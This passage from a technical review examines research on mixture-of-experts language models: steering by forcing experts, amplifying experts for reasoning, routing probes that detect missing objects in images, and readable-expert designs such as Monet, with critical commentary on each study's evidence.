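Athmaram and colleagues argue that steering works where each concept has its own path. These figures don't fit that explanation well. OLMoE has a separate path for every concept, yet steering barely affects it, while Qwen1.5-MoE has the fewest separate paths and steering affects it more.

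OLMoE's results also depend on how it weights its experts. It does not rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one, so the constant raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. Digits did not become more common. When the researchers kept the total at its normal level, the digit share rose from 0.043 to 0.281, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time, and religious words became no more likely than in the unmodified model.

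The experiments partly support the claim that experts perform a stated function, but only for whole paths at high weights, in one main model and for a few labels. They do not show that the model depends on these experts for that function. To test dependence, the researchers removed one religion expert in one layer when the model had selected it without being forced to, and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert. On 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts, removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the matched expert did, but the 95% interval included zero. Other experts may have compensated, so removing the whole path would be a better test.

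### Steering towards the text in the prompt

Other researchers force experts to make models more useful. One aim is to keep a model's answers faithful to a document in the prompt when the document conflicts with what the model learned in training. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, looked for experts whose use depends on whether a document is present. They ran the same questions with and without the document that contains the answer, and computed for each expert

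Δ = share of question tokens that select it with the document − share without the document

They then activated the experts with the most positive values and deactivated those with the most negative ones. An activated expert gets a score just above the highest in its layer, and a deactivated one gets a score just below the lowest. Activation is therefore gentler than adding 8, because the forced expert has only slightly more weight than the expert the router scored highest.

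The table gives the percentage of faithful answers before and after steering. The last row is a control, an ordinary multiple-choice reading test.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contradict each other | 28, then 45 | 74, then 88 | 40, then 45 |
| Document lacks the answer | 47, then 59 | 37, then 43 | 26, then 38 |
| Altered facts (FaithEval) | 52, then 57 | 35, then 42 | 68, then 70 |
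| Altered facts (CF-TriviaQA) | 81, then 85 | 52, then 64 | 82, then 82 |
| Altered facts (MQuake) | 81, then 97 | 83, then 97 | 97, then 94 |
| Control (MCTest) | 95, then 95 | 95, then 98 | 84, then 83 |

Qwen and GPT-OSS did better with steering on all five faithfulness tests, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison is with the unsteered models, so it does not show how much would change if the researchers activated and deactivated the same number of random experts.

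MCTest is also an easy control for this kind of steering. Its questions are about short stories included in the prompt, so relying more on the prompt can't hurt. Questions without a document would test whether the steered models can still answer from memory, the ability most likely to suffer.

### Amplifying two experts for reasoning

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, tried to improve reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-235B. They looked for experts that tend to run at the marker with which these models open their reasoning. Their measure is

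association = log₂[p(expert | marker) / p(expert)] / −log₂ p(expert and marker)

The measure is zero if the expert runs at the marker no more often than elsewhere, and one if it runs at every marker and nowhere else. They subtracted from it the same measure for the marker that closes the reasoning and for the word "Alternatively", which often signals a change of approach.

They then multiplied the router weights of the two highest-scoring experts by 64 whenever the router selected them. DeepSeek-R1 went from solving 22 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition to solving 25, and from 19 of the 2025 problems to 22. Qwen3-235B solved the same number of the 2024 problems as before and two more of the 2025 problems.

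The 2024 result is weak evidence because Wang and colleagues used those problems both to find the experts and to choose among 45 combinations of multiplier and number of experts. The 2025 problems are a fairer test, but a gain of two or three problems is small compared with the noise. When they amplified two random experts on the 2024 problems, accuracy ranged from 63.3% to 76.7%, a spread of four problems, depending on the multiplier, with no clear trend.

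With an instruction added to the prompt before the reasoning marker, DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.3% on the 2025 problems, the same as with the amplified experts. Amplification changed scores little on GPQA's science questions. Physics fell from 91.9% to 89.5%, and chemistry rose from 49.5% to 50.4%.

Even a reliable gain would not show what the experts do. The opening marker occurs once, at the start of every answer, so an expert associated with it may respond to the position or the formatting. Wang and colleagues call the "cognitive expert" a hypothetical construct.

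### Routing as a warning signal

Researchers can also use routing without changing it. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images. Such a model may name a color when asked "What color is the dog?" about a picture without a dog. The researchers tested whether they could use the routing of the word "dog" to detect that the dog was missing, before the model answered.

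A linear probe learned to predict whether an object was absent from an image, using the router's probabilities for all experts at the tokens that name the object. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, which gives 6,144 probabilities for each question. The probe learned from 20,000 pairs of images, each made up of an original photograph and a copy from which an editing tool had removed the object.

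On new pairs, the probe was right 98.5% of the time, and a separate probe for a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters was right 96.7% of the time. But probes on Qwen's hidden states were right about 98.1% of the time using a third as many numbers. The router computes its scores from the hidden state, so its probabilities can't contain information that the hidden state lacks. The advantage of routing is that each probability belongs to a specific layer and expert. The probe didn't depend on any single expert, though, since its largest weight made up only 0.16% of the total.

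The probe may partly detect traces of editing rather than a missing object, because only the images without the object had been edited. A comparison with copies from which the tool had removed a different object would separate these explanations. On a second collection of edited images, the probe ranked an image without the object above one with it in 81% of comparisons, down from 99.9% on the first.

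Guo and colleagues used the probe to decide when to ask the model to check that the object is there. The table shows the percentage of Qwen's answers that were correct.

| Images | No check | Check when the probe warns | Always check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 66.8 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Second collection | 83.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the extra instruction, and the probe mainly avoids unnecessary checks. It avoided about half of these checks in the first collection but only 16% in the second, where it falsely flagged 79 of the 115 images that contained the object. Across both collections, checking changed 32 of the 405 correct answers about falsely flagged images to wrong ones.

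Without the check, Qwen correctly answered only 37% of the questions about missing objects in the first collection. It usually answered as if the object were there, even though its routing differed when the object was missing. So a routing pattern can carry information that the model doesn't use.

### Building models with readable experts

If ordinary experts combine too many functions to control cleanly, another option is to train models with far more and far smaller experts. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, trained models with 262,144 experts per layer. They made this affordable by assembling experts from shared parts. In the simpler of their two designs, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and every combination counts as an expert:

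E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

U_i and b_i belong to an expert's first half, and V_j and c_j to its second. Pairing each of the 512 first halves with each of the 512 second halves gives 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts. The experts are not independent, since each half belongs to 512 of them. The layer computes with all the parts and multiplies the unselected ones by zero, so unlike an ordinary MoE, it doesn't skip any computation.

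The loss in quality was small at the sizes Park and colleagues tested. At 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters, their better design, which splits the experts differently, averaged 45.3%, 47.8% and 51.1% on eight tests. Dense models with slightly fewer parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.3%, 48.4% and 52.0%.

To remove knowledge of a subject, the researchers deleted every expert whose routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other subject. Across 14 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points in the targeted subject and 0.2 points in the others.

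The deletion was selective but left most of the knowledge in place. Monet's 1.4-billion-parameter model scores only about 35% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 2.7 points is roughly a quarter of its margin over guessing. Monet is hard to compare with other models because the deletions differed. No OLMoE expert met the criterion, so the researchers removed the most activated expert for each subject. In a dense model, they suppressed 6% of the neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts.

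The results for programming languages are more convincing. The researchers deleted the experts for one language at a time from a 1.4-billion-parameter version trained on code, then measured the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the other five (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
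| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

The researchers had identified each language's group of experts from routing alone. Deleting a group mainly harmed the model's performance on that group's language, although all six languages need similar programming skills. This is good evidence that the model depends on these groups for particular languages, but it doesn't show that each expert in a group has a single meaning.

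Ternovtsii and Bilak examined the single-neuron experts in their small models. Each expert always writes along one fixed direction, so they could list the words it promotes without running the model. One expert promotes "London", "Paris" and "Berlin", and another promotes "before", "after" and "prior". When they inspected the top ten words of all 8,192 experts, only about 15% had a single clear meaning, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. This conflicts with their description of these experts as having a single meaning by construction, since a single output direction can promote unrelated words.

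Removing one of these experts can have a large effect. After the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing the expert with the highest weight in one layer cut the model's probability for the word "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The researchers chose this expert because it was active on this prompt, so the result doesn't show that it serves medical language in general.

In a steering experiment with more prompts, Ternovtsii and Bilak shifted the router's input towards an expert for words about time. Across 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for", the median probability of such words rose by 321%, and their probability rose on all but one prompt. The increase was often much smaller for other categories, such as 19% for legal words and 3% for social ones. Steering two experts in different layers produced nearly the sum of their separate effects, while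 two experts in the same layer interfered with each other.

The special router selects experts by the direction of their learned vectors, but steering also worked in a comparison model with an ordinary linear router. There, it raised the probability of geographic words by 293%, compared with 107% for time words with the special router. Because the word categories differ, these figures don't show which router is easier to steer. The special router does make experts easier to find, because researchers can inspect its learned vectors directly instead of running test prompts. However, the model's perplexity is one to two points higher than with the ordinary router.
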